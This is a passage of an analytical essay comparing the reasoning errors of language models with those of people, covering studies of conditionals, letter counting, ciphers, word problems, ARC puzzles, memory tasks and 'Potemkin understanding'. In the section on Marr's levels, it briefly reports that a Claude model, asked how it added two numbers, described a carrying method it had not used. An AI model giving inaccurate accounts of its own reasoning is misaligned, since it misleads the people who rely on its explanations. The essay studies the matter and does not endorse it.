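A year-old study of conditional sentences covers more recent models and has a more complicated result. In logic, "if *p*, then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false:

*p → q is equivalent to (not p) or q*

Logically, the promise "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" leaves open what happens if you don't mow it. In conversation, most listeners take it to mean that you won't get the money. But they take "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" to mean that the pizza is there whether or not anyone is hungry. Linguists call sentences like this biscuit conditionals, after an example about biscuits on a sideboard.

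Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models draw the same inferences as people. In one item, Mary has said that if Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50, but the lawn has not been mowed. The model is asked whether, based on what Mary said, Paul got €50, and the expected answer is "no". In another, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven, but John isn't hungry. The model is asked whether there is pizza, and the expected answer is "yes".

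The researchers asked 313 people and 25 models such questions in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. They ran the models in October and November 2025. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all now have successors, and some small or old systems such as Falcon 7B and a version of DistilBERT.

When the condition was true, models did as well as people. When it was false, and the answer depended on what the speaker implied, people's accuracy stayed about the same overall and the models' fell sharply. These are the shares of expected answers in the second case:

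| | Promise ("no") | Biscuit conditional ("yes") |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% |
| Falcon 7B | 6% | 47% |

Gemini scored low on both the promises, where the expected answer was always "no", and the biscuit conditionals, where it was always "yes". Gemini must therefore have either reversed the expected answers or mostly said something else. Morosi and colleagues place it among 12 models, including GPT-5 and all three Claude models, that kept to the logical definition. By that definition, Mary's words don't settle whether Paul got the money, so the obvious reply is that one can't tell.

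That reply is logically correct. It is wrong under the answer key because the study is about what people infer, which is a reasonable thing to measure. But if "wrong" means illogical, the first premise is false. Gemini's answers to the promises are non-human in the sense that few people gave them, but they are errors only if the task is to understand a promise as a listener would.

The second premise also fails for the biscuit conditionals. Only 57% of people gave the expected answer, so a model that gave a different one did what many people did. The models differ from people here because their answers hardly vary. Most of the models gave the expected answer rarely or never.

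Eight models, including Llama 3.3, read every conditional as "if and only if", so they scored high on the promises and low on the pizza sentences. Morosi and colleagues attribute the models' failures in general to a bias towards literal meaning. That explanation fits the 12 logical models well but not these eight, because "if and only if" goes beyond the literal meaning. The eight seem to apply one rule to two kinds of sentence that people tell apart.

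Conditions were mostly equal. Models saw the same text as people, without extra instructions, and both could answer freely. But the researchers sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined, and the models' answers only into true and false. They also excluded people who got fewer than six of nine simple filler questions right. A person who typed "yes" every time would have got five right and been excluded, while Falcon 7B, which tended to say "yes" to everything, stayed in the models' average. The researchers also excluded people who identified as neurodivergent, so the baseline describes a somewhat narrower group than native speakers in general.

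Models built for explicit reasoning did no better than the others. This makes sense if many failures came from following logic too closely, because more careful reasoning would only lead to the same answer, which the answer key marks wrong.

### Letters the model does not see

Some errors are known to come from how models are built. Before a language model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens and replaces each with a number. It may cut "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives these numbers instead of letters, so it can count the letters only if it has learned from its training text how each token is spelled. In 2024, chatbots became notorious for saying that "strawberry" has two r's instead of three.

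People can make errors about letters for a related reason. In the 1970s the psychologist Alice Healy asked readers to mark every *t* in a passage and found that they missed the one in "the" especially often, apparently because they read such a common word as a unit. But someone asked to count the r's in the single written word "strawberry" can see every letter. Most wrong answers would probably come from people who thought the question was whether "berry" is spelled with one r or two.

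People and the model therefore don't take the same test, even when they receive the same question. The model's situation is closer to that of a person who hears the word and has to recall its spelling. Putting spaces between the letters gives the model easier access to them, as people have, because each letter then usually becomes a separate token. If the model then counts correctly, it could already count but lacked access to the letters. A model that reasons before it answers can get the same help by spelling the word out first.

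The answer "two" is therefore a fair example of a non-human error in ordinary use, where people type the word normally and expect a correct count. It is weak evidence about reasoning, because the model can fail before it has anything to reason about.

### The pull of a probable answer

Training can also affect which errors a model makes. Models trained to predict the next token, a procedure called autoregression, learn which sequences of words are common. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that models would therefore do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant.

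One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The decoder only has to shift each letter back, whatever the message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. When it failed, it tended to produce more ordinary text than the correct answer.

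The effect follows from the way a sensible guesser combines two sources of information:

*P(answer | message) ∝ P(answer) × P(message | answer)*

Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favours the correct word over a more common one by 20 to 1, but the common word is 100 times as frequent in ordinary text. Together, these odds favour the common word by 5 to 1. If the decoding were certain, the word's frequency wouldn't matter, so the error requires both a strong expectation and some uncertainty about the input.

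People have the same weakness when they are unsure of what they see or hear. Proofreaders, for example, overlook a misprint because they see the word they expect. But a person with a pencil and a printed alphabet can decode a cipher one letter at a time with almost no uncertainty, so the meaning of the message should make little difference. This is still a prediction, because the cipher experiments tested only models. To confirm that the error is non-human, researchers would have to give people both kinds of message and compare their drop in accuracy with the models' drop.

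In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It did far better than GPT-4 but still decoded only 47% of the least probable messages, compared with 92% of the most probable. Training for reasoning had reduced the effect of probability without removing it. Both models are now old, and new tests are needed to measure how much of the effect remains in current ones.

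Olawale Salaudeen, an organiser of the workshop that Stanford HAI describes, thinks the traits that explain models' behaviour may well be very different from people's. The cipher results are compatible with that view but don't require it, because a person and a model could both rely on expectation and differ mainly in how well they carry out the steps that should make expectation unnecessary.

### Details that should make no difference

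Arithmetic word problems offer another way to separate the steps of a solution from the text around them. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates, so that the names and numbers could change while the reasoning stayed the same. Models' scores varied between versions and usually fell when the numbers changed.

The researchers also added details that sound relevant but aren't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is

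*44 + 58 + 88 = 190*

because small kiwis are still kiwis. Several models subtracted the five and answered 185. Accuracy on problems with such additions fell by up to 65%, and even o1-preview, an early version of o1, lost 17.5%. Mirzadeh and colleagues interpreted the results as evidence that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason logically.

GSM-Symbolic gave these problems only to models, so the inference relies on the assumption that people would ignore the extra clause. They might not, because school problems rarely contain pointless information, and a cooperative reader may suppose that the writer mentioned the small kiwis for a reason, perhaps because Oliver threw them away. A model that subtracts the five small kiwis is reading more into the problem than is stated, whereas the logical models in the conditionals study failed by reading less into the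 text than people do. Together, these results are hard to explain by saying that models simply take words too literally, although they come from different models and tasks.

Humanity's First Exam is the closest modern counterpart to the test with changed names and numbers. Its variants also alter the surface of a question and keep its logic, and Kelly and colleagues cite *GSM-Symbolic* as a forerunner. GPT-6.2 Astra answered every variant correctly in 92.4% of the question families, which were chosen because an earlier model had failed on them. This suggests that the best models now handle such changes well. But the exam doesn't isolate the effect of an irrelevant clause, so it can't show whether they have overcome that weakness too.

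Research on schoolchildren suggests that irrelevant details can mislead people too. In 1984 the education researcher K. Denise Muth gave sixth-grade pupils word problems with and without extraneous information, and the extra information made their answers less accurate. Eleven- and twelve-year-olds are still learning to solve such problems, so educated adults would probably do better. But we can't call 185 a non-human answer without knowing how many adults also subtract the five.

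## Errors that people and models share, and whether the causes are the same

Many people accept the following argument because its conclusion is true: "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers." The argument is invalid, because the same reasoning would prove that horses are flowers, since they also need water.

Psychologists use the term "content effect" for cases where the subject of a problem changes people's answers even though only its logical form should matter. Peter Wason devised a well-known example in the 1960s. People see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people turn over the A but overlook the 7, which would break the rule if it had a vowel on the back. Most people get it right when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is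 that anyone drinking beer must be above a certain age.

In 2024 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported that language models show content effects too. They tested people and models on syllogisms, the Wason selection task and simpler inferences, and both tended to do better when the content supported the logic. The models they tested are now old, but the result undermined the common argument that a system misled by content can't be reasoning.

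### Soup, stoves and compass directions

Most people find formal logic difficult, so the errors that people and models share on it may be a poor guide to everyday reasoning. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, the psychologists Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan tested common sense instead. In one item, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the respondent chooses whether the soup gets "warmer" or "colder". In another, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the respondent chooses whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. The painting is still north, because turning around doesn't move it.

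The researchers used 433 items in 11 categories. Some were about the outcome of an event and others about its cause. The 142 participants, recruited online, answered 55 items each. The researchers excluded another 20 people who had failed attention checks or answered too fast. They also tested 46 models, including GPT-5.2 and many small ones that anyone can download.

People were right 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Of the models, Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model that was right 61% of the time, matched people's answers best. The table compares it with people in eight of the categories. The model's figure in the table is the average difference between the raw values it gave the right and wrong answers, and is positive when the right answers got higher values on average.

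| What the item tests | People correct | Gemma's preference |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |
| An action leaves its state unchanged | 79% | 2.7 |
| An action changes an object's position | 88% | 12.0 |
| An action leaves its position unchanged | 70% | −1.0 |
| Front, behind, left and right of distant places | 75% | 4.5 |
| The same for nearby objects | 67% | 1.3 |
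| Compass directions of distant places | 64% | −2.5 |
| Compass directions of nearby objects | 58% | −7.3 |

Across all categories and both kinds of question, the correlation between people and the model was 0.89. The same kinds of question were hard for both, but the spread of their answers differed. On an item with a preference of −7.3, the model would favour the wrong answer by odds of about 1,500 to 1, whereas people in that category were right slightly more often than wrong.

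The match was also weaker for single questions than for categories. In a follow-up with scenarios that differed only in the object named, the correlation was 0.40. In the main test, the match on single questions remained after Studdiford and Lupyan accounted for simple statistics, such as how often three words occur together.

The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), were less like people because they avoided many of the mistakes that people made. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote longer chains of reasoning on the items that people found harder, so a question may remain relatively difficult for a model that no longer gets it wrong.

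### Whether the soup answers are errors

The correct answer, according to the key, is that the soup gets colder. That assumes the soup is hot and stays on the table, but neither detail is in the item. A cooperative reader may suppose that Ali turned on the stove to heat the soup, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention the stove. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their problems have "some inherent ambiguity", which is why they asked for the more likely of two answers.

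In the follow-up, 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same about stew. The researchers treat the switch from coffee to stew as an irrelevant change that misled people. But people heat stew on a stove and usually drink coffee from a cup, so the switch gives readers relevant information about what Ali is probably doing. More than 99% of people rejected the keyed answer, which is at least as much reason to doubt the key as to doubt the people.

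The compass items are better evidence of shared error. No reasonable reading puts the painting south of Ali, yet people gave wrong answers 42% of the time in that category, so a model that makes this mistake is making one that people also make. However, content had a modest effect on these items. People did 6 percentage points better with distant places such as Chicago than with nearby objects such as a painting, and the margins of error overlap.

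The researchers tested a second group to check whether people were just being careless. This group had 70 people according to the main results and 49 according to the methods section. The researchers later repeated questions that participants had answered incorrectly and asked them to justify their second answers. The odds of a wrong second answer were 3.8 times as high after a wrong first answer as after a right one, and some people defended their mistakes in writing. Inattention can't easily explain this, although in the soup items a repeated "wrong" answer may just be a settled and reasonable interpretation.

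### Switching off parts of a model

Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people and models make these errors because both match patterns. They could intervene in the models, though not in people's brains, so they examined the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

For each item, they wrote three versions that changed the content but kept the answer, for example by replacing "painting" with "mountain", and three that changed a relation and therefore the answer, for example by replacing "North" with "South". They then ran the model on the original sentence while replacing one head's output with the output that head had produced for an altered version. They classed the head as sensitive to content if changing the content affected the model's answer more than changing the relation did, and as sensitive to abstract structure if the reverse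 was true.

Next they switched off groups of attention heads. Without the most content-sensitive heads, the model's correlation with people dropped quickly. Switching off the most abstract heads did less harm than switching off heads at random. The pattern held on average across 15 models.

This is good evidence that the models' resemblance to people depends on content-sensitive parts. But switching off these heads also lowered accuracy more than switching off the others did, and these heads tend to be in earlier layers, which later layers rely on. Some of the lost resemblance may therefore come from general damage to the models. A stricter control would switch off random heads from the same layers.

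The step from models to people is more speculative. We would expect content effects if human reasoning consists of pattern matching, but also if people understand compass directions abstractly and sometimes fail to use that understanding. The researchers note that a person who puts the painting south of Ali can think again and see the mistake.

### Reconstructing the wrong rule

An ARC puzzle can be answered wrongly in more ways than a question with two options. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. LeGris and colleagues tried to infer the rules that led to wrong answers, using a published collection of answers from more than 1,700 people to 800 puzzles.

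They left out blank grids, copies of the grids on display, and answers with only one or two wrong cells, which were probably slips of the mouse. That left 6,261 different wrong grids. The method then has four steps:

1. Start with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly.
2. Show a language model this program and one wrong answer, and ask it to edit a few lines so that the program would produce that answer.
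3. Run the edited program on the test grid.
4. Keep the program only if its output matches the wrong answer, with up to two stray cells allowed in larger grids.

The researchers collected 15 programs proposed by the language model for each wrong answer. They ran every program, which ruled out proposals that were plausible but mistaken. The remaining programs accounted for 49% of people's wrong attempts.

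One puzzle asks the solver to colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which should be red. The most common wrong answer is consistent with a rule that colours the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third. The researchers classify this error as picking the wrong attribute, the most frequent type among both people and models.

People's wrong rules were usually simpler than the correct ones. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, the programs for wrong answers were 19% shorter on average than the correct programs. The method is biased toward short programs because its edits can replace or disconnect lines but not add them. LeGris and colleagues therefore also ran it on correct answers, which shortened the programs by 5%, leaving 14 percentage points attributable to the errors. The method would still miss many errors that make a rule more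 complicated, and some of those may be among the half it couldn't reconstruct.

The researchers suggest that people settle for a rule that is good enough. Rules that worked for only some examples fit the first ones more often than the last, which gives this some support. But 77% of the reconstructed attempts fit none of the examples, and it is hard to see why someone would consider such a rule good enough. These people may have applied a sound rule badly, or used a different rule that happens to produce the same grid. For a typical wrong grid, the method found two programs that would produce it.

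### Rules that fit every example

In 1.7% of the reconstructed human attempts, the program reproduced every example but gave an answer that didn't match the answer key. LeGris and colleagues call the rules behind these programs alternative rules and accept that they are arguably as valid as the intended ones. These answers are errors only in the sense that the solver didn't guess which rule the designer had in mind.

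Models produced alternative rules more often than people did. On the 56 puzzles that people and all the tested models sometimes got wrong, alternative rules made up 6.7% of the reconstructed errors of Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model in the study. Another 40% of its errors came from rules that fitted only some of the examples. A better solver is more likely to reject a rule that contradicts the examples, so a larger share of its remaining errors may come from puzzles that allow a second solution.

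An unintended rule can also lead to the right answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a puzzle where the task is to find the shape at the bottom of a stack. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule worked for all the examples, because a shape with others on top of it shows fewer cells. It would fail on a similar puzzle if the bottom shape did not fill the smallest share of its rectangle.

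### Similar mistakes on different puzzles

LeGris and colleagues compared people with Qwen3.5-27B and with GPT-OSS-120B, which they ran at three levels of reasoning effort. The percentage by which programs for errors were shorter than those for correct answers fell as accuracy rose:

| | Accuracy | Extra shortening of error programs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 19% |
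| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 29% |

People solved 60% on a single attempt. The three GPT-OSS rows are the most informative because they come from the same model, which made more errors and produced simpler wrong rules when it reasoned less. This fits the idea that limited effort leads to oversimplification, at least in models.

The researchers trained three classifiers to tell human errors from model errors using simple features of the programs, such as how many times each operation appeared. Each classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a model's error as more machine-like than a human error on the same puzzle. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69 with all the models pooled. For the two configurations that were more accurate than people, they scored 0.57 to 0.63, which the researchers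 could not reliably distinguish from guessing.

The classifiers used only counts of operations, and only for the errors that the method reconstructed. A reader who saw the grids might do better. Even in the counts, model errors more often involved added arithmetic, while people more often skipped a step of drawing or recolouring.

When people and models both fail a puzzle, their mistakes look alike, but they tend to struggle with different puzzles. The rank correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations, so the puzzles people fail are a poor guide to which ones a model will fail. Part of the difference may come from the format, because GPT-OSS-120B processes only text and has to work out from a string of symbols which cells touch each other, while a person can see this at a glance.

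### Forgetting different digits

In memory tests, people and models failed on the same questions but made different mistakes. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, 2026). In one task, however, which involved repeating a sequence of digits, people managed 6.88 digits on average, while the models repeated sequences of up to 20 digits perfectly.

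The researchers then tried to make the models forget as people do, either by telling them to imitate someone with limited memory or by making them answer from at most four short notes that the models had written. This brought the models' scores closer to people's, but even when a model failed on the same trials as people, its mistakes were often of a different type.

| | People | Told to imitate a person | Limited to four notes |
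|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with the right number of digits | 55% | 87% | not reported |
| Chance of an error right after an error | 71% | 56% | 94% |

Models told to imitate a person typically repeated the whole sequence with one or two digits changed in the middle. Those limited to notes tended to cut it short, for example answering 3 1 0 3 4 when the sequence was 3 1 0 3 4 1 3 1. Wang and colleagues describe both patterns as unusual in people. Error consistency, which records only whether both test-takers failed, would not capture this difference. However, the models' errors were artificial, since they made hardly any without the special instructions or the notes.

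### What a shared error can prove

If a mistake proves that a model isn't reasoning, it must prove the same about people who make it consistently under the same conditions. Most critics would reject that conclusion about people, so they need some other reason to deny that the model reasons. Studdiford and Lupyan make this point about content effects, and it holds whatever causes the errors.

Showing that people and models make the same errors is much easier than showing that the errors have the same cause. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system, and two systems can match at one level but differ at another.

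| Marr's level | Question | For 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system work out, and why? | The sum of two numbers |
| Algorithmic | What steps and representations does it use? | Adding the digits and carrying, or some other method |
| Implementational | What physical parts carry out the steps? | Brain cells, or computer chips |

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how a Claude model does this sum. One pathway estimates the total at around 92. Another uses only the final digits to work out that the total ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which it hadn't used.

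Suppose a child and this model both answer 85. The child probably forgot to carry. The model may have estimated the sum too low, at around 86, but got the last digit right. The two give the same wrong answer for different reasons, and an evaluator couldn't tell this from one question.

The pattern of errors across carefully chosen questions is much better evidence about the underlying algorithm than any single error. For example, a child who forgets to carry should still get 32 + 41 right, because it needs no carrying, whereas a poor estimate could give 63 instead of 73. But like perfect error consistency, the pattern can't identify the algorithm on its own.

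High correlations don't settle whether the causes are the same either. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews experiments in which people and models rated how natural sentences sound. The best model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with people's. But putting an image before the sentence revealed a difference. People's ratings hardly changed, while the models' ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, as people's do when the sentence follows other text. People seem to have ignored the image, whereas the models treated it as part of the context.

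### When a sound method loses out

Researchers can look for causes inside a model. For syllogisms, they have found a group of components that correctly checks logical form. Other components respond to whether the content is plausible, and Queloz and Beckmann report that these can override the correct result. A model may therefore reject a valid argument about apples because one of its premises is absurd.

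Some psychologists explain human content effects in a similar way, as a quick judgement of plausibility overriding slower logical thought. This broad similarity makes it more credible that the errors have the same type of cause in people and models. But in many systems one process overrides another, and nobody has shown that the processes involved here are alike.

Errors that look non-human can also have ordinary causes. Researchers trained a small model to predict the turns of taxis in Manhattan. It nearly always chose legal turns, but its mistakes implied streets that could not exist, and the researchers concluded that it had not learned the city's map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later found an accurate map inside the model. On trips with forced detours, or much longer than those in its training, the model represented its position on the map too weakly and sometimes lost track of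 it. A driver with a perfect map would also attempt impossible turns if they didn't know which junction they were at.

Finding a representation inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it, as Millière and Rathkopf warn. The strongest evidence comes from changing the representation and observing the result. On a bracket-balancing task, researchers amplified the reliable components of models that had been failing. Accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%, which shows that those components could do the task but other components had outweighed them.

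### Different methods that work

A model may make the same errors as people while using a different method, and that difference doesn't prove that the model is incompetent. Millière and Rathkopf use the term mechanistic chauvinism for the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever its method differs from ours, even if it performs as well as people or better. Someone can make this mistake without making the one Buckner calls anthropofabulation, which is to exaggerate how well people perform.

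According to Queloz and Beckmann, the small model Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary numbers rather than counting around a circle of 12 positions. It does this with the same set of 28 artificial neurons that it uses for ordinary sums. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and later steps turn 14 into February. Few people would describe their own method this way, but it works for any month, and for weekdays and hours too, so it would be strange to say that the model can't add months just because it uses ordinary arithmetic.

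Millière and Rathkopf also say that we should not build physical details into the definition of an ability. If addition required brain cells by definition, no computer could add, whatever experiments showed. They recommend comparing systems at the level of algorithms.

A difference in method still matters in practice because it may affect where a system fails. A hospital has learned to check for the mistakes its doctors make, but those checks may not catch the mistakes of a model that reaches equally accurate diagnoses in another way.

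### Mistakes learned from text

Models might also share human errors because they learned them from human writing. Many people say that we use only 10% of our brains, and a model that repeats this may have picked up the claim without any of the thinking that made it appealing. (Most people who repeat it picked it up in the same way.)

New questions reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. The exact sentence about Ali and the painting probably wasn't in any model's training data. But people write about cities to the north far more often than paintings to the north, and a model that learns this difference could become less reliable about paintings. People may have the same weakness because they encounter the same patterns in language, or because they picture a room and lose track of which way is north. The control for simple word statistics in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* rules out only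 the crudest version of the language explanation.

Researchers could train two models on texts that differ only in how often they connect compass directions with indoor objects. If the gap between cities and paintings disappeared in one model, the wording of the training text would be the cause of the gap, at least in models. Researchers couldn't control a person's lifetime of reading this way, but they could teach people and models an invented set of directions and control every example both receive.

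Learning from text can also produce errors that people seem less likely to make. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that some models can name a celebrity's parent but can't name the celebrity when given the parent. Researchers call this the reversal curse, because models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". People also recall some things better in the order they learned them, such as the alphabet. A fair comparison would teach people and models the same new facts in one direction and test them in the other.

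### Potemkin understanding

An examiner who asks a student 20 questions about game theory uses the answers to judge how the student would do on thousands of others. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

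They express this formally. An interpretation *f* of a concept gives a verdict, valid or invalid, on every possible example or definition *x*. Let *c* be the correct interpretation and *H* the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions *S* is a keystone set if it is as small as possible and

*if f is in H and f(x) = c(x) for every x in S, then f = c*

Any person who answers all the keystone questions correctly has understood the concept. A model has "Potemkin understanding" if it answers them all correctly but misinterprets the concept. The name comes from the fake villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

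Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that tests made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand in the same ways as people. Their definitions support a weaker claim, that a test that is valid for people is also valid for models if both have the same set of possible misunderstandings. The test could still be valid if the sets differ, as long as it catches the misunderstandings that models have. For example, a model might believe that every haiku must mention a frog, which no person believes, but a single question about a haiku without a frog would expose the mistake. The warning is still useful, because examiners chose their questions to catch human misunderstandings.

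### Defining a concept and using it

Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples, produce them, and edit them so that they did or did not fit the concept.

| Task | Published "Potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
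|---|---|---|
| Recognising examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the error rate because the researchers scaled it so that guessing would score 1. In the best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB scheme the first line rhymes with the third. When asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft", then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

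The researchers say that no human would give this combination of answers. They tested no people, however, and rely on examples of failures that, in their judgment, someone who understood the concept would not make. *Agentic Large Language Models* repeats the claim that no human who could give the definition would fail in these ways, also without human data. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Its author guesses that people's error rate would be lower than the models', but wishes the researchers had measured it.

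People can fail in this way even with a very simple concept. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* describes earlier work by Lupyan in which people who could correctly say how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for an odd number. These people probably do understand even numbers and just slipped, but a defender of GPT-4o could say the same about "soft".

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write questions, answer them, and then grade the answers. By this test, the models' grades were wrong about 31% of the time. In the published example, a model correctly says that two people are third cousins if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers, but then marks that answer wrong. Many people who can define a second cousin would have to draw a family tree to check. The error may reflect trouble working through relationships in one's head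 more than a failure to understand the concept.

### Patterned errors and incoherent ones

Queloz and Beckmann doubt that "Potemkin" is the right name for the rhyming failure, because there is something behind the façade. The model could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise its own mistake. It may have lacked the ability to rhyme when it wrote the poem, or the ability may have been present but overridden, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. They also argue that explaining a task is better evidence that a person can do it than that a model can, because in people the abilities to explain a task, do it and spot errors in it usually go together, whereas in a model separate mechanisms may support them.

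*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) suggests that when someone who understands a subject makes mistakes, the mistakes follow a pattern that reflects the limits of their assumptions. By this standard, whether a model's errors are coherent matters more than whether they are human. A model that consistently wrote haikus of 5, 8 and 5 syllables would have a coherent but mistaken idea of a haiku, while one that wrote a correct haiku and then denied that it was one would not have a coherent idea at all.

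Mancoridis and colleagues measured this directly by asking models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking in a fresh conversation whether it was an example of the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself about a third of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason before they answer, scored 0.03 and 0.04. So even in early 2025, language models were not inherently incoherent, and all the models in the study are now long out of date.

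The missing human baseline would be fairly easy to collect. Researchers could ask people to define the same 32 concepts, keep those who answered correctly, and ask them to recognise, produce and edit examples, as the models did. Few members of the public could define Pareto optimality, so students who had taken a course in each subject would be suitable. They should also judge their own examples a week later, when they no longer remember which ones they had meant to be correct.
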